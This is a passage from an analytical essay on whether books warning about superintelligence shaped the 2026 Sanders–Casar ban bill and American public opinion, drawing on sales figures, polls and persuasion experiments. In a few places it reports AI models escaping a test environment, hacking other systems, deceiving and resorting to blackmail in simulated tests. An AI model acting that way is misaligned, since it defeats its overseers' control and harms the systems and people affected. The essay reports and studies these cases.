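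| 23 September 2026 | Sanders and Casar unveil the bill, while technology executives urge the United Nations to act |

Sanders was worried before the book existed, and the signatories of the open letter asked for much the same remedy a month after it came out. They included Hinton and Steve Bannon, among many thousands of others, which is useful to a politician who wants protection from criticism by either side.

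The sponsors said they were responding to events. Slashdot's *Bernie Sanders Proposes Artificial Superintelligence Ban Amid Rogue AI Hackings* (2026), quoting The Hill, reports that they cited a series of hacks involving "rogue" models. In a letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, quoted by Common Dreams, Sanders wrote that new stories appeared "almost every day" about companies losing control of AI. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, gives the same explanation for proposals from both parties.

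Sanders also relied on the industry's own words. In a post quoted in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he wrote that AI's leaders "acknowledge that they are building a dangerous technology that they can't control". Such an admission is more useful to a politician than a critic's accusation, because the companies can hardly dispute it. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that on the day he presented the bill, technology executives were pressing the United Nations to act.

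Here and Now's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026) shows Hinton talking to journalists after the senators' briefing, a week before the bill's formal unveiling. Sanders and Casar had announced the ban 13 days before he spoke, so his remarks that day didn't prompt it, though he may have won them supporters. He could well have influenced Sanders earlier, since he had been warning about AI in public since 2023. His own book wasn't out yet.

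Researcher-authors are divided on the bill. Gary Marcus, who told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, still wants one and could accept a temporary pause lasting years. He opposes the bill because he thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far.

By November Casar was giving priority to something narrower, a ban on recursive self-improvement, the process behind I. J. Good's intelligence explosion.

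## Readership, news coverage and opinion polls

Politicians also respond to voters, so a book could influence Congress even if no member read it. It would first have to reach a great many people, directly or through the news, and change their opinions.

The best sales evidence is for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its first week on sale, it ranked eighth on the New York Times hardcover nonfiction list and seventh on the list that also counts e-books (both dated 5 October 2025). The Times does not publish its sales figures, so these ranks don't show how many copies were sold.

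Other rankings allow a rough estimate of sales. Publishers Weekly (2025) prints lists from BookScan, which collects sales of printed books from most American booksellers. Yudkowsky and Soares's book was not in the hardcover nonfiction top ten in its first week, so it sold fewer copies than David McCullough's *History Matters*, which was ninth. The following week's list gives McCullough's total as 15,205 copies, of which 5,988 were new, so he had sold about 9,200 the week before. In its second week, Yudkowsky and Soares's book was outside the top 25, where the last book sold 3,694 copies. BookScan can therefore have counted at most about 12,900 hardcovers in the first two weeks, compared with 170,124 in one week for Kamala Harris's campaign memoir.

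The two rankings don't conflict. The Times puts advice books and cookbooks on a separate list, and five of the ten books ahead of Yudkowsky and Soares on the BookScan list are on it.

E-books, audiobooks and foreign sales would raise the total. Even so, advance orders, which count as first-week sales, probably fell well short of the 20,000 that Soares had hoped for. MIRI (2026) later thanked its supporters and said the book might never have become a bestseller without their help. The institute spent far more producing and promoting the book than it earned from it.

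The label "bestseller" can be weak evidence of a large readership. The publisher's page for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls it a New York Times bestseller, and in August 2014 it ranked 17th on the newspaper's monthly list of science books.

Far more people must have heard Yudkowsky and Soares than read their book. According to MIRI, their interviews and other appearances had received millions of views by December 2025, though some views lasted only a few seconds and some people watched several interviews. Media coverage also gave Kurzweil an audience beyond his readers. Geraci describes a 2009 *Rolling Stone* profile of Kurzweil, by a writer who didn't share his beliefs, and a documentary about him that sold out at the Tribeca Film Festival.

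### Readers among robot enthusiasts

Geraci also surveyed robotics enthusiasts and found that 30 percent of them had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book, most often one by Moravec or Kurzweil. He recruited them through robots.net, a website for people interested in robots, and "elsewhere". His article doesn't give the number who answered.

People who visit such a site and volunteer for a survey are probably keener readers than other hobbyists, and someone who had read Moravec had an extra reason to take part. The 30 percent figure therefore can't be extended to roboticists in general, let alone the public. It does show that some people who build robots for pleasure had read the books. The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, whom Geraci quotes, joked that singularity books were as common in computer science departments as pictures of the Rapture in evangelical bookshops.

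A readership this small can matter if it includes future researchers and donors, but it can't visibly change the results of a national poll, so a book that changes public opinion must do so mostly through people who haven't read it. The United States has roughly 267 million adults, so 12,900 copies is one for about every 20,000 of them. If every buyer read the book, believed it and convinced ten other people, about 142,000 people would have changed their minds, or about 0.05% of adults. A poll of 2,400 people has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so sales could be thirty times higher without any visible effect.

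### Thirty years of The New York Times

Newspapers are one way for an argument to reach the public. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft searched The New York Times from January 1986 to June 2016 for paragraphs that mentioned AI. They paid online workers to judge whether each paragraph was optimistic or pessimistic and whether it contained particular hopes or fears, such as better healthcare or the loss of control over machines.

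Coverage of AI rose sharply after 2009. Optimistic coverage was two to three times as common as pessimistic coverage over the whole period. But towards the end, the share of AI articles that mentioned fear of losing control was more than three times as large as in the 1980s. Hopes for AI in healthcare and education also grew.

*Superintelligence* appeared in July 2014, so it can't have started a rise in coverage that began five years earlier. It may have contributed to the growth in fear about control, but other warnings and films may have too. Two months before the book came out, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek used the release of the film *Transcendence* as the occasion for a newspaper article warning about superintelligence. *Ex Machina*, in which a robot escapes by manipulating the men who are testing her, followed in 2015. The influence of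 the film-makers, the professors and Bostrom is very hard to separate, especially because the professors were using the films to make their case.

Other researchers have since found a darker tone. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study by Sanguinetti and Palomo, who used an "AI anxiety index" to measure the tone of newspaper headlines before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Coverage and negative feeling both increased after the launch. A separate analysis of articles in *Wired* found that positive and negative language both grew stronger. These results are compatible with those of Fast and Horvitz, whose data ended in 2016 and who analysed whole paragraphs. Headline writers also have more reason than reporters to alarm readers.

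Counting happy and unhappy words can miss a change in what people are arguing about. Anthis and colleagues looked for such changes in their collection of articles and posts from 2018 to 2024. Their software placed words used in similar ways close together in a mathematical space, then used the words' positions to sort the texts into topics. The researchers then held two rounds of interviews with AI professionals about what the topics meant to them.

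The researchers describe three debates. The first is about method, specifically whether people design AI from the top down or its abilities emerge as developers add computing power. The second is about mind, with views ranging from AI as a passive tool to AI as a humanlike "digital mind". The third is about morality, especially whether to slow AI down. The books on superintelligence take sides in all three. The researchers set out to build a theory, however, and did not test what caused any frame to spread. ChatGPT was also released between the two rounds, which would be the obvious explanation for any difference between them.

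In its December 2025 appeal, MIRI said that "grown, not crafted", the book's phrase for how companies make AI, was increasingly part of public discussion. The phrase may have caught on, but Anthis and colleagues found people already arguing over the underlying idea in material that ends the year before the book came out. MIRI also said that journalists now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence and that strangers and friends seemed more aware of it, but it gave no counts for either claim. It said it needed to hire someone to measure which of its arguments were working.

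### Hopes and fears before ChatGPT

Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal surveyed a representative sample of about 1,000 people in Britain for *Scary Robots* (2019). They described eight common ideas about the future of AI and asked how much each one excited or concerned people. The four hopes were longer life, an easier life, machines that satisfy every desire, and greater power and security. The four fears were that people would lose their humanity, become obsolete, grow apart, or face a machine uprising.

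Of the ideas about AI in the survey, only a longer life and an easier life excited respondents more than they worried them. Kurzweil also promises his readers longer life, but respondents who liked that idea did not necessarily want to become software. The best-known ideas concerned automation, followed by AI becoming more powerful than people. The British public therefore already knew the central idea of these books in some form, though they could easily have learned it from films. A quarter of them thought that AI meant robots.

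In July 2019 a team from Google and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 10,005 people in Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, India, Nigeria, South Korea and the United States. The team left AI undefined and let people describe their feelings about it in their own words, as Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*. Coders sorted the answers under 92 labels, including "AI takes over", and then into the four groups in the title. Worry was prominent in the richer countries, while people in Brazil, India and Nigeria were more excited. South Koreans stressed usefulness.

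The influence of English-language authors and Hollywood does not easily explain the worry, because the Nigerians took the survey in English and were among the enthusiasts. The samples also differed in makeup. Respondents in India and Nigeria averaged about 30 years of age and were mostly men, and online panels in poorer countries tend to overrepresent cities. Kelley and colleagues warn that Indian panelists are known for giving the answers they think the questioner wants.

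Films had a far larger audience than any of the books. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19 percent of respondents had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. In another American survey, 58 percent said they got information about AI from films, television and social media.

Brauner and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate short descriptions of possible futures, including one in which AI considers humans a threat. The public generally saw more risk and less benefit than the experts did, which suggests that people do not simply absorb their fears from experts. It also means that the researcher-authors who warn of extinction are not typical of the experts in this sample. Brauner and colleagues also cite Neri and Cozman's argument that experts' public statements can draw attention to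 dangers such as extinction, which are based more on what experts say than on actual incidents. Experts could influence public fears in this way and still generally see less risk than the public does, if people pay most attention to the most alarmed experts.

### How wording changes the answer

In the spring of 2023, pollsters began asking Americans whether they thought AI would kill them. ChatGPT had been out for a few months, and the open letter calling for a pause had appeared in March. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

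The research group Rethink Priorities polled 2,407 American adults online a few days later and adjusted the results to match the population. Jamie E and Moss (2023), in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, compare some of the answers with those from a survey the group had run in April. YouGov and Reuters/Ipsos also asked about the end of humanity that spring. The answers depended heavily on the question:

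| Poll, 2023 | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April | How likely is extinction from AI? (answer in words) | 66% said "not at all likely" |
| YouGov, April | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Reuters/Ipsos, May | Does AI threaten humanity's future? | 61% said it does |
| Rethink Priorities, June | What is the chance of extinction from AI by 2100? (answer as a percentage) | Half said 15% or more |
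| Rethink Priorities, June | Do you agree with the extinction statement? | 59% agreed |
| Rethink Priorities, June | How much do you worry about AI in daily life? | 68% said a little at most |

This table could be used to support a campaigner's claim that most Americans fear human extinction or an AI company's claim that hardly any do. Public opinion can't have moved from "not at all likely" to 15 percent in seven weeks, but the answer format may explain the difference. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely may pick the lowest option when the choices are words, but type 5 or 10 when asked for a number.

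The mean estimate in June was 26 percent, which is misleading because a minority gave very high figures. The most common answer was about 1 percent, and 13 percent of people said zero. Jamie E and Moss warn that people who give a probability don't necessarily understand what it implies.

People can agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority without worrying much about it. If 59 percent agreed with the statement and 68 percent worried a little at most, at least 27 percent must have done both.

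Rethink Priorities later asked a new sample to explain their answers and reported the results in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. Among those who disagreed, the most common reason, given by 36 percent, was that other problems mattered more. Many of them objected to the comparison with nuclear war, so they might have agreed with a statement that left it out. Another 23 percent said AI would not cause extinction, and 22 percent said it wasn't a threat yet. Only 3 percent dismissed the idea as science fiction.

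One respondent remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". Others said that a machine only does what people program it to do, that it has no body, or that someone could just switch it off. Bostrom and Russell had answered these objections at length, but these respondents had evidently not encountered the answers or not been convinced by them, which is to be expected in a sample of people who disagree.

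### The same question asked again

In 2015, within a year of the publication of *Superintelligence*, Monmouth University asked Americans whether they worried that intelligent machines could one day threaten the existence of the human race, and 44 percent were very or somewhat worried. When Monmouth repeated the question word for word in January 2023, the figure was 55 percent.

*Life 3.0* and *Human Compatible* came out between the two polls, as did many films and television series, home voice assistants, and ChatGPT. With only two polls, eight years apart, nobody can tell whether the rise was gradual or happened in the last two months before the second poll.

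The Pew Research Center has more often asked Americans the milder question of whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

| Pew survey | More concerned than excited | Events since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | |
| December 2022 | 38% | ChatGPT's release, about two weeks earlier |
| August 2023 | 52% | ChatGPT's spread, GPT-4, the pause letter, the extinction statement |
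| August 2024 | 51% | Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* |
| June 2025 | 50% | *AI Snake Oil* and *The AI Con* |

The entire rise in concern occurred between December 2022 and August 2023, when none of these researchers' books came out. Concern then stayed level while the researchers published several. This is good evidence that concern can rise substantially without a new book, and that publishing one isn't enough to cause such a rise.

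Apart from any effect of the books, researchers' public statements and actions may have added to concern about AI in 2023. Russell signed the pause letter that Tegmark's institute published, Yudkowsky argued in *Time* that the letter asked for too little, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May so that he could speak freely about the dangers. The experience of using ChatGPT may also have added to concern, and Pew's question covers jobs and privacy as much as extinction.

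Rethink Priorities asked about daily worry in mid-April and again in early June, before and after Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement. The share who worried at most a little fell from 71 to 68 percent. Jamie E and Moss calculate that a random person from the June survey had a 52 percent chance of being more worried than a random person from the April survey, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The two events therefore had little or no immediate effect on everyday worry, though people may still have come to take the danger more seriously without worrying about it every day.

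A book can't have caused a rise in public concern that came before its publication. When concern rises afterwards, the book is only one possible cause, and the publisher may even have timed the release because people were already worried. Steady poll figures don't prove that a book had no effect, since it may have offset a decline in concern as people got used to the technology. Researchers can learn more by giving people a text and surveying them before and after they read it.

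Pew's June 2025 survey is a useful baseline because it took place three months before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. Later polls will be difficult to interpret because other things could also have influenced public opinion. MIRI promoted the documentary *The AI Doc*, released in March 2026, which it considered as valuable as the book for alerting the public. The book's anniversary post in September 2026 listed other events from that year, including the summer's hacks by AI companies' own models. News coverage of those hacks could also have made people afraid of losing control of AI.

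### Wanting rules without being afraid

Support for regulating AI was high long before most people had heard of chatbots. In a large 2017 European survey that Kelley and colleagues cite, 61 percent of people viewed AI and robots positively and 88 percent wanted the technology carefully managed, so at least 49 percent held both views. In an American survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, 82 percent favoured careful management.

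People can like a technology and still want rules for it, as they do with aeroplanes and medicines. In an earlier survey by Rethink Priorities, 48 percent of Americans leaned towards thinking that AI would do more good than harm, and 31 percent leaned the other way. The group's polling that spring still found support for regulation and even for a pause on some kinds of AI development.

More recent polls show the same preference. In the spring of 2025, still before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, Gallup found that 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. About two weeks after the book came out, Tegmark's institute polled 2,000 American adults, and 64 percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody ever should.

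The second result is closer to the book's proposal, but it comes from an organisation that campaigns for a prohibition and published the poll alongside its open letter that October. The 64 percent includes both people who would never allow superhuman AI and people who would allow it after enough testing. A respondent could choose either answer without accepting the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose. Jamie E and Moss make the same point about the 2023 statement, noting that someone who agrees that preventing extinction should be a global priority may still oppose a particular law meant to prevent it.

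## Experiments on what such arguments do to readers' beliefs

Several researchers have tested how arguments about the danger of AI affect people's beliefs. Their studies used a talk, headlines, short articles and single paragraphs, but no whole books, so the results show the effects of brief exposure.

### An audience at Harvard

The closest thing to a test of a book's effect on beliefs was a public talk that Nate Soares gave at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's views just before and just after the event. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

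The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe if companies went on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5 percent to above 95 percent. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match both answers for 89 of them. With each range counted as its midpoint, their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

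The paper's abstract reports a more striking figure, a rise in the median from 50 to 70 percent. With ranges this wide, the median can jump 20 points when a few people near the middle move up one range, so the average is a better guide.

People who knew little about the subject moved most:

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
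| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers' estimates may have risen more than the experts' because the experts already knew the arguments. The four groups started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain the difference. But the expert group had only ten people, two of whom changed their answers. The survey also asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so people surprised by the talk may have decided that they had known very little.

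Newcomers' confidence also rose, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs, but an hour with a fluent speaker could equally have this effect on anyone.

This audience was unusually concerned about AI risk even before Soares spoke. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16 percent, less than a third of the Harvard audience's starting figure, though the researchers' question didn't include the assumption that companies would go unimpeded. Before the talk, 93 percent of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a national poll in July 2023, 70 percent of voters agreed with the same statement, as did only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

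Soares co-wrote the book and the study and gave the talk, and his co-author chaired the discussion. The answers were anonymous, which helps, but people who have just spent an hour listening to an author may still be inclined to agree with him. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they weren't convinced. Kestin and Soares admit most of these problems. The most serious is the lack of a control group, a similar audience that heard a talk on something else.

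### Two older tests

Two earlier studies show why the control group matters. Both are now mainly of historical interest, because the public has seen much more of AI since.

In 2023 researchers showed news articles and videos about the danger from AI to 500 residents of the United States and the Netherlands, in ten groups of 50. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose 6.8 points, from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. The rise was almost the same as at Harvard, although these participants started far lower. Videos had a larger effect than articles. This study had no control group either, and its measure of awareness counted everyone whose answer rose without subtracting those whose answer fell.

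A year later, two researchers who had been collecting arguments about AI risk tested eleven of them on about 570 Americans. One was a dummy, which had the same introduction as the others, about a threat to humanity, but argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music. Participants found it more compelling than most of the real arguments. It did poorly at raising their estimates of the danger, but so did some of the real arguments, and the researchers thought its results looked much like those of the others.

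The real arguments raised the average estimate by only 1.3 points. In the main round, 20 percent of people raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them and the rest kept them the same. An argument that AI is dangerous seems unlikely to reassure 15 percent of its readers, so much of this movement was probably people failing to give the same number twice. When the researchers printed counterarguments underneath the arguments, three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them, though that trial had only 40 people.

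The Harvard audience's belief in Soares's argument rose even though it also heard counterarguments, but he was on stage to answer them. Someone reading his book alone sees only the objections he chose to include, and may read a hostile review soon afterward.

### Content and wording

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test between January and May 2026, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They paid Americans with no background in computing to read one of five randomly assigned packets about AI, each seven or eight pages long, and kept the 815 people who passed a comprehension test. Four of the packets explained AI systems neutrally. The fifth, which the researchers called "Doomsday", combined excerpts from a paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on AI models that resorted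 to blackmail in simulated tests.

Among the 97 people who read the Doomsday packet, the average rating of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85 on a five-point scale, and confidence that testing can make AI safe fell from 2.17 to 1.85. These drops are 10 and 8 percent of the scale's four-point range. The researchers calculate that the first result is about 147,000 times as likely if the packet changed people's views as if it did nothing. This ratio measures the strength of the evidence that views changed, not how much they changed.

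Readers of the four neutral packets moved slightly the other way on both questions, and the Doomsday readers ended up about half a point more negative than them on each. This comparison is a better measure than the Doomsday readers' before-and-after change, particularly for safety testing, because the researchers asked different questions about it before and after.

The result that matters most for these books concerns fear of losing control of AI. Hou and colleagues call the evidence on this inconclusive, because agreement with statements about it fell by 0.14 points among readers of the Doomsday packet. But the second set of statements was harder to accept than the first. The first included the claim that people may come to rely too much on AI, and the second included the claim that people may be unable to turn it off. Readers of the neutral packets were given the same two sets, and their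 agreement fell more, by between 0.29 and 0.75 points. So the Doomsday packet probably did make people readier to believe that AI could escape control. It had no clear effect on whether they expected AI to replace human workers.

The experiment mainly tested the effect of wording. Critics such as Emily Bender object to describing software in human terms, because a word like "hallucination" suggests that a program has experiences. The researchers wrote two versions of each neutral packet. One said that nobody fully understands how AI models "think", and the other said that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. Readers' answers about AI's effect on society and about safety testing differed by about 0.03 points between the two versions, a small fraction of the Doomsday effect. On twelve of the thirteen measures, the evidence favoured the conclusion that wording made no difference, and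 on the other it was unclear.

This experiment suggests that readers respond much more to what a text claims than to human-like wording, such as when Yudkowsky and Soares write that a chess program "wants" to win. It can't rule out that a whole book of such wording has a gradual effect, and an experiment in Germany with 862 people did find that machine-like wording made readers trust AI somewhat more.

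*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021) describes a nationally representative survey in which some people read about AI as social progress and others read about it as a Pandora's box. The first group was more willing to support AI. Adding pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. Films may still have taught the public to fear AI, since seeing a still picture differs from watching a whole film.

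### Does extinction distract people from present harms?

Sceptics such as Bender and Gebru complain that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. Participants read five headlines, with opening sentences, about existential risk, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI, while a control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in topic but not in quality of writing.

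The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. That is about half the size of the Doomsday effect, and people read far less, but the questions were different.

If the complaint were right, concern about present harms should have fallen. The three experiments give a mixed answer:

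| What people rated after reading about existential risk | Experiment | Change |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | First, 3,000 people | +0.18 |
| The same | Third, 4,800 people | +0.12, uncertain |
| How serious present harms would be (1 to 10) | Second, 3,000 people | −0.42, borderline |
| The same | Third, 4,800 people | +0.11, indistinguishable from zero |

The only sign of distraction is the fall in the second experiment, and it disappeared when the researchers repeated the question with more people. The repeat deserves more weight because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5 percent threshold three or four of those would look positive by chance alone. Across all the groups, people thought present harms more likely than existential ones, including those who had just read about existential harms.

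Hoes and Gilardi have good evidence that an individual can worry about both dangers. But the complaint about distraction is largely about limited resources, such as newspaper space, research grants and committee time. Rating scales can't measure competition for these resources, because people can give both dangers high scores. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, makes the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on funding and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible.

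Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that policymakers had not ignored present harms as interest in existential risk grew. They conclude that the complaint that existential risk distracts from present harms is largely unsupported. That is reasonable, but attention to both subjects could rise while one still gets less than it would have had on its own, and experiments on readers cannot show whether this has happened.

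### Giving the arguments to experts

Russell hoped to change the minds of AI specialists, and one study offers a small test of whether his writing can. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people who worked on AI or had published research on it. The 111 who took part rated nine statements, read a short text and, if they got that far, rated the statements again. Field assigned one of four texts at random:

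- a piece by Russell on why AI might not share human goals
- Bill Joy's essay from 2000, which is mostly about other technologies
- a dramatic forecast of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention extinction, for comparison

The experts were slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They rated Russell's piece the most convincing of the four. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so Field could have detected only a large effect.

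In a comment, one expert objected to a text that extrapolated from computing trends, and compared its reasoning to that of Kurzweil's books. A reader who has rejected one book on superintelligence may be harder to persuade with the next.

Many of these experts didn't know the arguments. Field found that 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Those who knew the safety literature were more worried. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise machines more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger, so their worry may explain their familiarity.

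Field's experts barely changed their minds, though they should have been easy to persuade by the pattern seen at Harvard, where the people who knew least changed their minds most. The experts had spent years working with AI and probably judged a few pages of argument against what they had seen for themselves.

### Believing, worrying and acting

An author who wants a treaty needs readers to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

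Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, behind weapons of mass destruction, mental health and inequality. They ranked last or second to last in most groups, and their highest rank was fourth, among people aged 18 to 24.

This result is limited evidence against the message of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, whose title the paper uses as an example of a message that people will reject because it reminds them of death. The researchers admit that they have no direct evidence for that explanation. Forcing people to choose only ranks the messages, so the lowest-ranked one may still persuade some people. Three sentences are also a small sample of what an author could write about extinction. Participants did not have to sign anything, and the researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI and have their own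 strategy to recommend.

The results of these studies conflict less than they seem, because the researchers measured different things. Kestin and Soares measured belief, which is fairly easy to change. Hou and colleagues measured something closer to worry, a general sense that AI is bad for society, and reading eight pages changed that too, though neither study asked people to give anything up.

It is harder to change how much priority people give the risk, and the results depend heavily on how the question is asked. At Harvard, the share who strongly agreed that extinction should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent, but people can agree to any number of global priorities. When Trippenbach and colleagues made people choose, they prioritized jobs over extinction. Rethink Priorities found something similar among people who rejected the 2023 statement on extinction. Many of those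 who said AI was not a threat yet also said that other threats were more imminent, while fewer than 9 percent said that AI would stay under human control, so a better argument about the control problem would not have addressed the objection many of them had.

Willingness to act is the hardest to change, and none of these researchers observed what people did afterwards. Someone who fully believed in a 57 percent chance of human extinction would surely find it hard to think about anything else. Most of the Harvard audience presumably went on with their day as usual, which suggests that people don't fully believe such numbers.

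Hearing about real events may affect people more than hearing warnings. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), from the consultancy Engagious, describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they listened. In the first round, Engagious quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Before the second round, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An OpenAI model had broken out of its closed test environment, hacked other systems and used deception. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this story, and catastrophic risk no longer sounded like scaremongering. Most participants hadn't heard of the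 incident, and many were horrified.

Engagious gives no figures and changed other parts of the script between rounds, so this evidence is suggestive at best. But it fits earlier warnings, since the atomic scientists and Rachel Carson could also point to harm that people had seen. Yudkowsky and Soares had to make up the story of Sable. A year later, campaigners could describe a real escape, which may persuade more people than the invented one did.

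The focus groups also supported six policies, including government testing and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Persuading people that AI could kill everyone may therefore be unnecessary for ordinary regulation. It's probably necessary for a worldwide halt, which was not one of the six.

### What 100,000 readers could change

If 100,000 Americans read one of these books, and each reader's estimate of the risk rose by 6 points, as it did at Harvard, and stayed there, the average among the country's roughly 267 million adults would rise by 0.002 points. That is far more readers than the number of printed copies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* can have sold in its first two weeks.

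Both assumptions are generous. With no control group, some of the 6 points may come from the setting or from answering the same question twice, and people who buy a book don't always finish it. Nor did any of these researchers ask people again weeks later, so the effect may have faded within days. The result is so small, though, that better assumptions hardly help:

| Who moves | By how much | Change in the average for all adults |
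|---|---|---|
| 100,000 readers | 6 points | 0.002 points |
| The same readers, and ten friends each | 6 points | 0.02 points |
| 10 million people who see an interview | 1 point | 0.04 points |
| Half of all adults, after months of news coverage | 2 points | 1 point |

The book would need about 44 million readers to raise the average by one point through reading alone. Any large effect on public opinion has to come through the press or conversation, and even one widely watched interview does very little. Conversation may be more persuasive than the press. At Harvard, questions from Kestin and the audience took up about 48 of the 61 minutes, so the 6-point change may be due more to discussion than to the book's argument as Soares first presented it.

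A book could also matter without changing average opinion if it reached a few hundred legislators, officials and advisers, who have more political influence than most adults. LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes an experiment by Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information and some just described the think tank. The researchers measured interest by counting who clicked on the links and who signed up for a webinar. Stories drew as much interest as expert information, even though the subject was technical.

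A click shows interest, not agreement, and the emails were about ethics and economic competition rather than extinction. Still, the experiment suggests that an author who tells a good story is as likely to get a legislator's attention as a specialist with a briefing paper.
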